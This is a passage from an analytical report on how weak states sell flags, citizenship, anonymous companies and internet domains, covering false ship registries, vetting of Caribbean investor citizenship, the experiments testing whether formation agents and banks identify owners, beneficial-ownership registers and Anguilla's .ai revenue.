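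Some owners don't register again and keep flying the flag they have lost. Others hold certificates from a "registry" that the flag's government has never heard of. The Democratic Republic of the Congo brought the problem to the IMO in 2017, when it found about 73 ships using its flag without permission. The business has since grown much larger. Lloyd's List, the shipping newspaper, has identified at least 50 websites that offer ship or crew papers without any government's authority, most of which have appeared since the start of 2024.

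Many of the countries whose flags are used falsely have no international registry. Infomarine's *Flag states rush to flush out fake registries* reports that Tonga told the IMO it had not run one for over 20 years, but that at least 12 shadow-fleet ships had been broadcasting its flag. Malawi, which is landlocked, discovered a fake Malawi Ship Registry and reported it to Interpol. The number of ships falsely flying its flag then fell from 27 to eight, according to the Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags*. In late 2025 Windward found 45 ships using a registry in the name of the Netherlands Antilles, which was dissolved in 2010.

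Eswatini's case is less clear. According to Lloyd's List's *Eswatini shipping registry flagged as 'false' operation by IMO*, an Indian-backed company set up an Eswatini registry in Singapore and insisted that it was legitimate, but the IMO could not establish that the government had authorised the registry, and classed it as fraudulent. Maritime Gateway's *IMO highlights two fraudulent shipping registries* reports that shipowners who had paid for the flag then found their vessels listed as "False Eswatini". Some of these owners may have believed the registration was genuine.

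A ship can also return from a forged flag to a genuine one. The Institute for Security Studies' *African ship registries* reports that the tanker Range Vale claimed to be registered in Zimbabwe until Zimbabwe disowned the certificate. The ship then continued trading under the flag of Sierra Leone.

### How many false flags?

The published counts differ widely because they measure different things. IMO's database covers ships of every type. It lists a flag as "unknown" when a ship has left one register and nobody has confirmed the next. It lists a flag as "false" only when the supposed flag state has confirmed that the ship has no right to fly it. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026) gives the newest total, 587.

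Windward counts only tankers that sail international routes and broadcast the flag of a fraudulent registry. Its quarterly figures appear in Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration* and The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions*. Kpler, another data company, estimates how many ships are at risk of using fake flags, according to FleetLeaks' *Maritime Risk Soars* (2026). The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a think tank, tracks the tankers that move Russian oil. FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026) summarises CREA's results.

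| Who counts | What they count | Results |
|---|---|---|
| IMO | Ships of all types with a flag that the named state has disowned | 470 at the end of 2025; 529 noted in April 2026; 587 in November 2026 |
| Windward | Tankers broadcasting a fraudulent registry's flag | 285 in late 2025; 290 in early 2026; 275 in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Kpler | Ships at risk of using fake flags | 157 in November 2025; 354 in October 2026 |
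| CREA | Russian shadow-fleet ships under false flags | 101 in October 2025; 45 at the end of June 2026 |

IMO's figure depends on governments noticing and reporting the abuse, so it can rise because more of them have started to check. It also misses ships whose supposed flag state isn't checking. A ship comes off the list when it is registered under a real flag. Windward's count doesn't require a government report, but it leaves out all cargo and container ships. Subtracting 275 from 587 therefore doesn't give the number of other ships with false flags.

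*IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports that IMO's list of falsely flagged ships has grown by nearly 11% since April. Most of that growth came early, as the list had already reached 580 ships when The Maritime Executive reported the second-quarter figures and has grown by only seven since. In 2025, by contrast, the list roughly doubled.

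The fall reported by CREA and the rise reported by Kpler could both be real if false flagging has moved from ships carrying Russian oil to ships carrying Iranian oil. Windward detected 278 ships with links to Iran using false identities between August and early November 2026. The false flags they used most often included those of Nicaragua and Anguilla.

### The IMO study and the new guidelines

IMO's Legal Committee set up a group to study fraudulent registration and possible remedies, and received its final report in April 2024. A second group, which worked by correspondence, looked for weaknesses that let fraudsters abuse IMO's own numbering schemes. Fraudsters had deceived IMO as well as port officials, some by sending it forged documents to obtain genuine identification numbers and others by posing as a country's official registry. IMO responded with a central database of registry contacts,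 in which governments name the bodies that may register ships for them.

In March 2025 the committee decided to write guidelines on how states register ships. It had expected to finish in 2027 but approved them in April 2026. The guidelines would allow only a state's own officers, its consulates and formally authorised agents to register ships. Under them, a government that hires a private operator should have a contract that sets out the company's tasks, what it must report and how officials will supervise it. Registries should also keep screening owners after registration, answer promptly when another state asks whether they have removed a ship, and let anyone check a certificate online.

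These measures are all voluntary, and the text, by its own terms, adds no obligations to existing treaties. The supervision rules would help a government that has lost track of its contractor, but they would do much less about one that likes the fees and would rather not know. Online checking should work well against forged certificates if the inspector reaches the real registry's website rather than a convincing fake, so the central list of contacts matters. The most useful and cheapest step for a country without an international registry is to tell IMO, as Malawi did, that every ship flying its flag is falsely flagged.

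### What a forged flag is worth

A shipowner can quickly buy a flag to use as cover, and the fee is probably small compared with the value of the cargo. CREA found 113 shadow-fleet ships using false flags over nine months of 2025, carrying oil worth €4.7 billion in total, or about €42 million per ship. However, RUSI's analysts note that constantly changing flags, with new intermediaries and companies each time, becomes expensive.

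A false flag leaves the ship stateless. Windward notes that it also invalidates the ship's insurance and classification, so a coastal state may have to pay for any oil spill. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho holds that any state may enforce its laws against such a ship, but Article 110 itself covers only boarding and checking. Estonia detained the tanker Kiwala in April 2025 after its supposed registration in Djibouti turned out not to exist. On 1 December 2026, a European naval force boarded the Soufia 1 in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it had no nationality.

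For a while, very few navies checked whether a ship's flag was genuine. CREA counted about 15 Russian shadow-fleet ships under false flags in December 2024 and 101 at the peak in October 2025. The number fell by more than half once European governments began boarding the ships in earnest. Many of the owners then sought genuine flags. Windward tracked nearly 70 tankers that had switched to Russia's register since May 2025, 40 of them after the boardings and seizures began in December 2025, according to Maritime Data. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?* warns that acting against an openly Russian ship is far riskier than detaining a falsely flagged one. Russia has already sent a fighter jet to escort one tanker and a missile-armed corvette to escort two others. Legally, a genuine flag from Comoros or Gabon also places a ship under the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction,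 but neither government can send a corvette to protect it, and either can remove the ship from its register when a larger state complains.

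## Citizenship for sale: how well are buyers checked?

Citizenship normally lasts for life and passes to the buyer's children, unlike a ship's flag, which an owner can often replace within days of losing it. The selling government therefore has one good chance to check who the buyer is, before it grants citizenship.

Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, St Kitts and Nevis, and St Lucia all sell nationality, a trade known as investor citizenship. St Kitts and Nevis began selling it in 1984, and more than 100,000 people have since bought citizenship of one of the five, according to Gestión's *Islas caribeñas quieren salvar sus lucrativos pasaportes dorados ante amenazas de UE* (2026).

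### What the buyer gets and what the seller earns

The entry price is about US$200,000, and the passport gives visa-free access to about 140 countries and territories, according to Caribbean News Digital's *Unión Europea exige a cinco naciones del Caribe eliminar los programas*. The sociologist Kristin Surak, who spent years interviewing people in the trade for her book *The Golden Passport* (2023), found that most buyers are newly rich people from outside the wealthy democracies, and that few plan to live in the country whose passport they buy. They want easier travel and business abroad, and a way out if their own government turns on them.

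The applicants' nationalities mostly fit that account. Dominica's largest groups in 2024 were 967 Iranians, 629 Syrians and 348 Chinese, according to the European Commission's *Citizenship by investment programs (CBIPs)* (2025). But 163 Americans applied to Antigua that year, the third-largest group there. Americans have little need for an Antiguan passport to travel, so they were presumably buying one as insurance, like the German family in Nauru.

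A second nationality also gives a customer a different document to show a bank. In 2014 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime office, warned banks that some people were using St Kitts and Nevis passports to hide their identity and evade sanctions. It believed Iranians were still getting these passports after the government had announced a ban on Iranian applicants. Some of the passports didn't show where the holder was born. Canada imposed a visa requirement that November, and St Kitts and Nevis recalled the passports to add the missing details. Changing their names also makes investors harder to identify, and IMI Daily's *EU Commission Seeks to Make “Investor Citizenship Schemes” Grounds for Visa-Suspension* reported that all five countries have allowed this to some extent.

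Consular protection is probably the weakest benefit of a purchased citizenship. Small island states have few embassies, and a state traditionally cannot protect a dual citizen against his other country of citizenship. Dominica, for example, could do little for an Iranian-born Dominican arrested in Tehran.

The income ranges from useful to vital for the sellers. The European Commission puts it at 39.8% of Dominica's GDP in 2024, and the IMF recorded a fall to 30.9% for 2025. In St Kitts and Nevis, where the minimum contribution is $250,000, the income halved from 10.85% of GDP in 2023 to 5.39% in 2024. Vanuatu, the main seller in the Pacific, charged about $130,000 for a single applicant. The Guardian reported in 2021 that the sales had supplied 42% of the country's government revenue in 2020.

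Some of these shares may overstate what reaches the treasury. The European Commission puts St Lucia's share at 8% of GDP in 2024, which would be roughly $200 million. The Rio Times' *St. Lucia Replies to EU Over Passport Sales* (2026) reports that the scheme earned about $24 million last year. Sales may have collapsed, but the higher figure may also include money that buyers put into hotels and other private projects.

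Hurricane Maria did damage worth more than two years of Dominica's GDP in 2017. The government says it spends the income from selling citizenship on recovery, The Rio Times reports. Rejecting an applicant who would pay $200,000 costs Dominica about as much as 18 of its residents produce in a year.

### Who does the checking, and who pays

In *Marketizing Sovereign Prerogatives*, Surak (2021) points out that a state selling citizenship sets the market's rules and is its only producer. This creates conflicts of interest, and buyers and other governments may doubt the state's word. She finds that states respond by dividing up the work and hiring outsiders to do part of the supervision. The Caribbean sellers do both, in the five steps the European Commission describes.

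A licensed marketing agent finds the buyer abroad, and an authorised local agent sends the application to the government's citizenship unit. Agents earn fees and commissions, and much of that income depends on the sale going through. They have good reason to turn away hopeless applicants, who waste their time, but much less reason to investigate applicants who might be approved.

A bank then checks where the money came from. It earns fees from the transaction, but it also risks losing the accounts it uses for international payments. Caribbean banks hold these accounts at larger foreign banks, known as correspondent banks, which can drop a client that handles dirty money. *Saint Kitts and Nevis secures 2030 wind-down of its Citizenship by Investment* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives protecting these banking links as one reason for closing the scheme. The bank may therefore have the strongest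 motive of any checker to refuse an applicant, though it knows more about the applicant's money than about his past.

An international due-diligence firm checks the applicant's identity, security record and reputation. Applicants normally cover the cost through a fee to the government, and the firm earns the same whatever it finds. This is better than paying the firm for each approval, but the government chooses the firm, so one that kept finding problems might worry about losing its next contract.

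The Joint Regional Communications Centre, part of the Caribbean Community's security agency, then checks applicants for security and immigration risks. It gains little from any single approval, but it can find only what other countries' police and intelligence services have shared.

Finally, the citizenship unit approves or rejects the application. If the unit approves it, a minister makes the final decision. Both work for the government selling citizenship, which collects the main payment only if the application succeeds. In this procedure, the outside checkers can warn the unit and the minister but take no part in the decision.

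### Why the rejection rates mislead

The five countries received 10,573 applications in 2024, down from 13,113 in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). One application can cover a whole family, so there are far more passports than applications. St Kitts and Nevis has issued about 56,000 passports under its scheme since 2015, more than its resident population.

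Nobody seems to have a reliable total for the region. The European Commission estimates 107,625 passports, but the figures in its table add up to about 137,000, even without counting St Lucia. Renewals may account for some of the difference.

The table below gives the published rejection rates, then the same rejections as a share of the previous year's applications. St Lucia's 2023 figure is the regional total minus the other four countries' figures.

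| Country | Applications, 2023 | Applications, 2024 | Rejections, 2024 | Published rate | Rejections in 2024 as a share of 2023 applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigua and Barbuda | 685 | 1,733 | 30 | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Dominica | 4,068 | 3,893 | 255 | 6.5% | 6.3% |
| Grenada | 2,297 | 420 | 93 | 22.1% | 4.0% |
| St Kitts and Nevis | 1,987 | 223 | 98 | 43.9% | 4.9% |
| St Lucia | 4,076 | 4,304 | 227 | 5.3% | 5.6% |

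St Kitts and Nevis's published rejection rate is about 25 times Antigua's, but the country is almost certainly not 25 times as strict. The rate divides a year's rejections by the same year's new applications, although many of the rejected people had applied earlier. New applications to St Kitts and Nevis fell by almost 90% in 2024, so its officials must have spent much of the year on older files. They issued 6,437 passports, far too many to have come from that year's 223 new applications. The same method gives St Lucia a rejection rate of 126% for the first four months of 2025, when it rejected 151 applications and received 120.

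The second calculation isn't right either, since some people apply and get an answer within the same year. But it puts all five countries between 4% and 6.3%, which suggests they are about equally strict.

In its *Eighth Report under the Visa Suspension Mechanism* (2025), the European Commission treats low rejection rates and short processing times as reasons to doubt the checks. Short processing times are the stronger reason, because a foreign police force may take weeks to answer a question. A true rejection rate of 5% could be consistent with good vetting, because agents drop people they expect to fail and bans on particular nationalities keep out others before they apply. Some applicants also withdraw when the questions get awkward, as one did in Nauru, and a withdrawal may not count as a rejection.

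Those bans differ by country. Dominica is the only one of the five that accepts Iranians, which probably explains why they were its largest group. None of the five excludes Syrians. A more useful measure than the rejection rate would be how many buyers later turned out to be criminals or under sanctions, and how many of those a reasonable search would have caught. The European Commission figures don't include either number.

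### Three failures

Mehul Choksi, an Indian jeweller, became a citizen of Antigua and Barbuda in November 2017. He left India in January 2018, weeks before Punjab National Bank reported a fraud of nearly $2 billion. Indian prosecutors accuse him of playing a central part in it, which he denies. Antigua's citizenship unit said afterwards that he had supplied a clean Indian police certificate and that its own searches had found nothing to disqualify him. The check on his record in India failed, since the authorities there had cleared a man they would be seeking within months. But former business partners had already filed complaints against him in India, so a more persistent investigator might have found a reason to wait. Choksi lived in Antigua and fought extradition for years. Belgian police arrested him in April 2025.

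Ministers were at fault in Cyprus, which expanded its sales after a banking crisis in 2013. In 2015 the cabinet approved citizenship for Jho Low, a Malaysian financier. Newspapers had been linking him for months to billions missing from 1MDB, a Malaysian state fund. American prosecutors charged him in 2018, and he has denied wrongdoing. An official Cypriot inquiry reported in 2021 that 53% of the 6,779 citizenships granted under the scheme were unlawful. Many had gone to investors' relatives whom the cabinet had no legal power to naturalise, so better background checks on them would not have helped.

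The European Commission found in January 2022 that Vanuatu had given citizenship to people listed in Interpol's databases. Searching those databases is a quick, basic police check, so either nobody ran it properly or somebody ignored the result. Vanuatu also accepted applicants of nationalities that most other sellers refused. The EU has since ended visa-free access for Vanuatu's citizens.

### The reforms, and the evidence that they work

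In February 2023 the five Caribbean governments agreed on six principles with the US Treasury, whose main worry was money laundering. They would refuse anyone another of the five had rejected, interview applicants, and check each one with the national financial intelligence unit, which receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions. They would also commission an independent audit every year, recover passports they had revoked, and stop accepting Russians and Belarusians.

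By August 2024 the governments had put four of the six into effect, according to the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank's *Third US-Caribbean Roundtable on Citizenship by Investment Advances Implementation* (2024). The audits were unfinished, as was the recovery of revoked passports, which matters because they still look genuine. Countries were still sharing information about rejected applicants bilaterally, without a common system for instant alerts. Dominica, at least, can revoke citizenship it has sold, and in 2024 it did so for 68 investors for fraud or concealing facts.

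The ban on Russians had the clearest effect. Russians were by far the largest group of applicants to Grenada in 2023, with 1,759, and Grenada's applications fell by more than 80% the next year.

In March 2024 the governments started to sign an agreement on a minimum price of $200,000, meant to stop the five countries from undercutting one another. Dominica had been charging as little as $100,000. Buyers do seem to compare the countries, since applications to Antigua more than doubled as those to St Kitts and Nevis collapsed. In the first four months of 2025, Antigua received 78 applications, compared with 1,733 in the whole of 2024, and St Lucia received 120, compared with 4,304. Applications to Grenada and St Kitts and Nevis, which had already fallen steeply, came in faster than in 2024. A higher price may put off people who can't afford it, but successful money launderers can afford it.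 It improves vetting only if governments that no longer compete on price become more willing to reject applicants.

Interviews are now compulsory but can take place by video, and the European Commission objects that a video call doesn't verify who is on the screen. Fingerprints and facial images should help confirm identity. In September 2026 St Kitts and Nevis opened an appointment-only suite in central London where its citizens can enrol theirs, according to the St. Kitts and Nevis Citizenship Unit's *St. Kitts and Nevis Citizenship Programme Opens VIP Biometric Enrolment Suite* (2026). Biometrics can expose somebody who returns under a new name, but they would not have stopped Choksi, because he applied under his own name.

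The most ambitious reform is a shared regulator, the Eastern Caribbean Citizenship by Investment Regulatory Authority. The government information service SKNIS (2025) reported that the five governments signed the agreement in September 2025 and had all written it into national law by December. According to IMI Daily's *ECCIRA and the future of Caribbean Citizenship by Investment programmes*, agents, property developers and due-diligence firms will need the regulator's approval. Buyers will have to spend some time in the country, and their passports will last five years. A shared database will make it easier to spot people who apply to one country after another.

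The July 2025 draft of the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank's *Agreement Establishing the Eastern Caribbean Citizenship by Investment Regulatory Authority (EC CIRA)* (2025) also provides for a cap on approvals and for escrow accounts, which hold the buyer's money until both sides have met their conditions. If the regulator approved the firms that check buyers, each government would have less control over them. However, a council of ministers from the five selling states governs the regulator, so the sellers are still supervising themselves, though now as a group.

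Some evidence suggests that officials have become stricter. St Lucia rejected 227 applications in 2024, compared with 97 in the previous nine years combined. It rejected another 151 in the first four months of 2025. Most of the other evidence concerns new laws and procedures, and doesn't show much about whether fewer criminals get through. The EU evidently wasn't satisfied, since in a June 2026 letter it asked the five to permanently exclude people under EU sanctions and to tighten vetting for every nationality by September, according to SKNVibes.

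The same letter asked them to close the schemes however good the vetting became, which weakens the incentive to improve vetting. A seller with a closing date has less future income to lose by letting in a crook than one that expects to be in business for decades, and it may be tempted to sell as much as it can before it closes. St Kitts and Nevis will take applications until 31 January 2029, and its Prime Minister's Office promises not to lower prices or standards in the meantime. People who have already bought citizenship will keep it, according to the St Kitts and Nevis Citizenship Unit's *The Citizenship Unit Confirms Programme Timeline to 2030* (2026).

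### Only a human being can become a citizen

In the regulator's draft agreement, the word "person" covers companies, which can take part in this trade as marketing agents, promoters or developers. But the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank draft defines a citizen as "an individual who has been granted citizenship", and applicants have to provide fingerprints and a facial image.

A company that let an AI system make its decisions therefore couldn't become a citizen of Dominica at any price. It could only pay for a person to become one. The checkers would interview that person, and the bank should ask where the $200,000 came from, which could lead it to the company. If the application succeeded, the passport and the right to consular help would belong to that person, who could stop cooperating with the company at any time and remain a citizen. The company couldn't transfer the citizenship to anyone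 else.

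## Anonymous companies: can a buyer stay hidden?

A company can't become a citizen, but it can own a ship or lease an internet domain, and officials then have to find out who controls the company. This is hardest with a shell company, which has no staff or trade and exists mainly to hold assets or bank accounts. Findley, Nielson and Sharman report in *Global Shell Games* that anyone can set one up within hours or days for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Most shell companies have lawful purposes, such as holding shares in other companies.

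### How a chain of companies hides its owner

Suppose a businessman wants to own a tanker without anyone connecting him with it. A company in the Marshall Islands owns the ship and is named on its certificate. A second company, in the British Virgin Islands, owns all the shares of the first. The second company's shares are in the name of a nominee, who holds them for the businessman under a private contract. Both companies have nominee directors, who work for the firm that set the companies up and sign what the client asks them to. The businessman is the beneficial owner of the tanker, but his name appears only in the private contracts and perhaps in the firm's files.

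A Dutch investigator looking for the businessman has to trace the companies one at a time. The ship's certificate leads to the Marshall Islands, where officials may be able to name the company in the British Virgin Islands. Officials there may be able to name the nominee. The investigator then needs a legal order to make the firm open its files. Every step depends on another government's help. Nobody has lied, since each document correctly names the legal owner. One firm told the researchers that "no information is taken, so none can be given". If the businessman's firm never asked him for identification, a court can't make it produce any.

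Several of the best-known cases involved shell companies from rich countries. In 2009 a search of a plane in Bangkok turned up North Korean weapons bound for Iran. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane, and there was no information on who controlled the company. Teodorin Obiang, the son of Equatorial Guinea's president, owned his $35 million mansion in Malibu through Californian shell companies.

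### Asking 3,773 agents for an anonymous company

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international rules against money laundering. By 2012 its rules required countries to ensure that their authorities could get "adequate, accurate and timely information" on who owned and controlled companies. More than 180 countries had committed to its standards. But company registers recorded very little, and the researchers knew of only one, Jersey's, that held the names of beneficial owners. In practice the rule depended on formation agents, the firms that set up companies for clients, which were supposed to ask each client for proof of identity and keep a copy.

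The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether they did by sending 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries in 2010 and 2011, posing as 21 invented consultants. Each consultant said he wanted a company to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his business confidential. He asked what it would cost and which identity documents he would have to send. The researchers never bought a company. Once an agent had answered, they wrote back that they no longer needed one.

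They varied the emails and assigned the versions to agents at random. The low-risk customer, who served as the comparison case, came from one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. A second customer came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and advised on government procurement. A third was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who lived in Saudi Arabia and worked for Muslim charities, a combination that international guidelines treat as a warning sign of terrorist financing. In other versions, a low-risk customer mentioned the FATF rule, or the penalties for breaking it, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

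About 60% of the emails got no reply. Of the agents who replied, 22% asked for no identification, and about 26% asked for some but did not require certified copies. A quarter asked for a certified copy of a passport or similar document, which the researchers counted as full compliance. The rest refused the business. The table below covers the international sample, which included only 63 American agents. The remaining replies in each row asked for uncertified documents.

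| Customer | Emails | No identification needed | Certified identification needed | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Mentions the FATF rule | 391 | 9.0% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% |
| Mentions penalties | 383 | 7.6% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
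| Offers to pay extra | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |

The customer who looked corrupt was as likely as the low-risk one to get an offer with no questions about his identity. Agents also asked him for certified papers less often, which worried the researchers because the rules call for more scrutiny of such people, but most of that drop comes from agents who didn't reply. Among those who did, 33% asked him for certified papers and 34% asked the low-risk customer. They seem to have ignored the warning signs rather than welcomed them. The terrorism profile deterred agents, but one still offered that customer an anonymous company "for an extra $25".

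Findley and colleagues conclude that a significant share of agents would break the rules for money, but the evidence for this is mixed. When the customer offered to pay extra, fewer agents asked for certified papers, but offers without identification also fell, though that drop could be due to chance. Reminding agents of the rule changed little. In a separate American sample, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, cut offers without identification from 11.1% to 7.6% of emails. American agents apparently worried more about their own tax authority than agents elsewhere did about an international body.

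### Stricter in the Caymans than in Delaware

The differences between countries surprised the researchers most. To be offered a company without having to show identification, a customer would have had to approach about 25 agents in tax havens, 12 in developing countries or eight in rich ones. The researchers received no such offers in eight places where they made at least 25 approaches, including Jersey, the Cayman Islands, the Bahamas and the Seychelles. St Kitts and Nevis and Dominica, which both sell citizenship, ranked above Switzerland and well above Britain. One agent in St Kitts asked for certified copies of a passport and two utility bills, along with two reference letters.

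In the American sample, 41.5% of replies required no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Only ten of the 1,722 American agents asked for certified papers. Agents in Wyoming, Delaware and Nevada were among the most willing to supply an untraceable company, and were the most likely to sell to foreigners. The United States didn't license formation agents or require them to identify their clients, so many of them ignored an international standard without breaking American law.

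The comparisons could have been distorted if careful agents ignored suspicious emails. To check, the researchers asked the agents who had never answered a harmless question, whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that too, which suggests that suspicion was not the main reason for their silence. A harder problem is that an agent who asked for no identification by email might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. The country rankings also rest on small samples, and the researchers found the agents through Google searches because no complete list existed.

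Tax havens probably did well because larger countries had spent years pressing them to tighten their laws, partly through public blacklists. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared the agents' replies with the laws in 61 countries and territories. By 2015 many havens had stricter laws than most of the larger economies that had been pressing them. Places with stricter laws in 2010 tended to have more careful agents, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation. Among the major centres, the United States had by far the widest gap between its laws and what its agents did.

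The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. Offers without identification rose from 8.7% to 10% of approaches, requests for certified papers fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, and refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The two rounds used different pools of agents, so the small rise in anonymous offers may not reflect a real change. But a decade of new laws on company ownership had produced no visible improvement.

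### Would a bank find the owner?

A shell company is of limited use without a bank account, and banks are supposed to look harder at riskier customers. To test whether they do, the same researchers set up 12 real shell companies and trusts in places including the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea, Pakistan, Delaware and Britain. They then asked 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms for accounts, according to *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ).

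In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) found that banks barely distinguished, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies, although signs of terrorist financing did lead to more refusals and non-replies. The companies' stated annual revenue, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million, made no difference. The researchers suspect that bank staff mostly follow a routine. In about a third of the replies that asked for documents, the bank didn't specify that they had to identify the beneficial owner, so any representative's documents would have been enough.

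These were first replies, and some banks would presumably have asked harder questions before opening an account. But David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, said in 2019 that the preventive measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate", because too many banks only ticked boxes.

### Registers that record what companies declare

Governments have also tried to put owners' names in official registers. FATF strengthened its standard in March 2022, and countries must now require companies to hold information on their beneficial owners. A public body must hold it too, unless the country has an equally efficient alternative. The standard doesn't require the register to be open to the public.

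Britain opened a free public register of the people who control companies in 2016, but for years nobody checked the entries. Findley and colleagues found entries for a Mr Jesus Christ who lived in "Heaven" and a Mr XXXXXX. Since November 2025 new directors and controllers of British companies have had to prove their identity, and existing ones had about a year to do so. This should remove invented people from the register, but it won't reveal a nominee who proves his own identity and doesn't mention the person giving him instructions.

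The European Union had required its members to give the public access to their registers of company owners. In November 2022 its Court of Justice struck down that requirement in a case about Luxembourg's register, because full public access interfered too much with owners' privacy and personal data. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed public access almost at once, though the authorities could still search the registers. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, and presumes that journalists and campaigners working on money laundering qualify. Member states had until July 2026 to write those rules into national law.

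Britain's Parliament voted in 2018 to push the overseas territories towards public registers of company owners, and the government later set 2023 as the target. Gibraltar opened one, but the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands chose to limit access to people who can show a legitimate interest, much as the EU has done. Company agents in those two territories may well know more about their clients than British agents do, but outsiders can see less of that information.

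A false entry can still help the police, since lying to a register is usually an offence and easier to prove than money laundering. Public access also lets journalists spot entries that a busy official would miss. But nobody can confirm an owner without comparing the declaration with bank records, contracts or the agent's files, and few registers have the staff to do that. These laws also treat every chain of companies as ending with a human, even if one of the companies leaves its decisions to an AI system.

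### The American reversal

In January 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most companies to tell the Treasury's FinCEN office who owned them. The information was for the authorities and was not open to the public. Reporting began in 2024 and covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. That left about 20,000 foreign companies registered to do business in the country, and they don't have to name their American owners.

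The Treasury made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and promised to delete the information that Americans had already filed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that the change would spare millions of law-abiding business owners a burden without harming national security. The deletion may be harder to defend than the exemption because, as davidlopezkurtz points out in *Shall Be Maintained*, the Act requires FinCEN to keep ownership information for at least five years after a company ends.

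More than 20 state attorneys general sued in October. They argue that the government can't repeal a law by writing a rule, according to Singh's *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership reporting rules* (2026). They have also asked the court to stop the deletion, but Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says it was unclear whether FinCEN had already begun. If the states win, American companies may have to report again.

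For now, the main federal check on who owns an American company happens when it opens a bank account. Banks must still ask about beneficial owners, although FinCEN is legally required to revise that rule too. Given how banks responded in the experiment, this check is a weak substitute for a register.

### What a weak state can still offer

A buyer who wants only secrecy has little reason to go to a small island, where the agent may ask for more documents than one in Wyoming would. Weak states must therefore be earning their fees from things no American state can sell, such as citizenship of Dominica or the right to sail a ship under Gabon's flag. Some buyers may also want a government that asks few questions after the sale, such as one that lets a tanker keep its flag despite complaints from abroad.

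Buyers can combine the two by using a company from a rich country to own a ship under a weak state's flag. The registry may then know no more about the owner than the company's formation agent found out. The IMO's guidelines on ship registration don't rule this out. In such a case the weakest check may be in Delaware, and a reform in Gabon would help only if the registry demanded proof of ownership that the American agent had never collected.

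Staying hidden is also risky for the buyer. The businessman with the tanker depends on nominees who legally control it. If one of them sold the ship and kept the money, the businessman would have to tell a court that he was the real owner to get it back.

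## Internet domains and satellite filings leased to foreign firms

Small states obtain country-code domains and satellite filings through international bodies, and their usual customers for both are companies. A country-code domain is the two-letter internet ending of a country or territory, such as Anguilla's .ai. A satellite filing is a government's claim to use certain orbits and radio frequencies, which it submits to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Dominica can grant citizenship on its own, but Anguilla needed another body to assign it .ai. That affects who controls the right once a foreign firm has leased it.

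### From country code to registry contract

Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people, has the internet ending .tv because TV is its code in the standard international list of countries, as Domain Name Wire explains. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) delegates each ending to a manager, and IANA's records determine whose computers the rest of the internet consults for names with that ending. IANA is part of ICANN, a Californian non-profit that coordinates internet addresses. The manager can run the registry, the database of names, or hire a firm to run it under a registry contract. Retailers called registrars sell the names to the public.

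A territory must be on the list of country codes to have its own internet domain, but it doesn't have to be independent. Anguilla, a British territory, has .ai. Buyers don't need any tie to the island. A registrar typically asks for contact details and payment, and a company can register a name as easily as a person can.

### Does Anguilla's .ai income add up?

For nearly three decades, Anguilla's internet domain, .ai, rarely supplied more than 5% of government revenue, according to UWI Five Islands. Demand rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In October 2024 the government signed a five-year agreement with an American company, Identity Digital, which took over the registry in January 2025. Anguilla Focus' *ai domain surge brings EC$230m windfall to Anguilla in 2025* reports that the government's income from .ai rose from EC$104 million in 2024 to EC$230 million (US$85.3 million)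 in 2025. The 2025 income equals about US$5,700 for each of the island's 15,000 people.

The reported $85.3 million can be checked against published prices. Domain Name Wire puts the wholesale price at about $140 for the compulsory two-year term, and Identity Digital keeps 10%, so the government should get about $126 each time somebody registers or renews a name. A million names renewed every two years would bring in about $63 million a year, far less than the reported figure. But customers pay for both years at the start, so a year of rapid growth brings in more cash than a steady one.

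| Step | Estimate for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Names at the start of 2025 | 598,007 |
| Names in January 2026 | about 1,000,000 |
| Net growth | about 402,000 |
| Older names due for renewal, assuming half | about 299,000 |
| Payments of $140 each | about 701,000, or $98.1 million |
| Identity Digital's 10% | $9.8 million |
| Government's share | $88.3 million |
| Reported income | $85.3 million |

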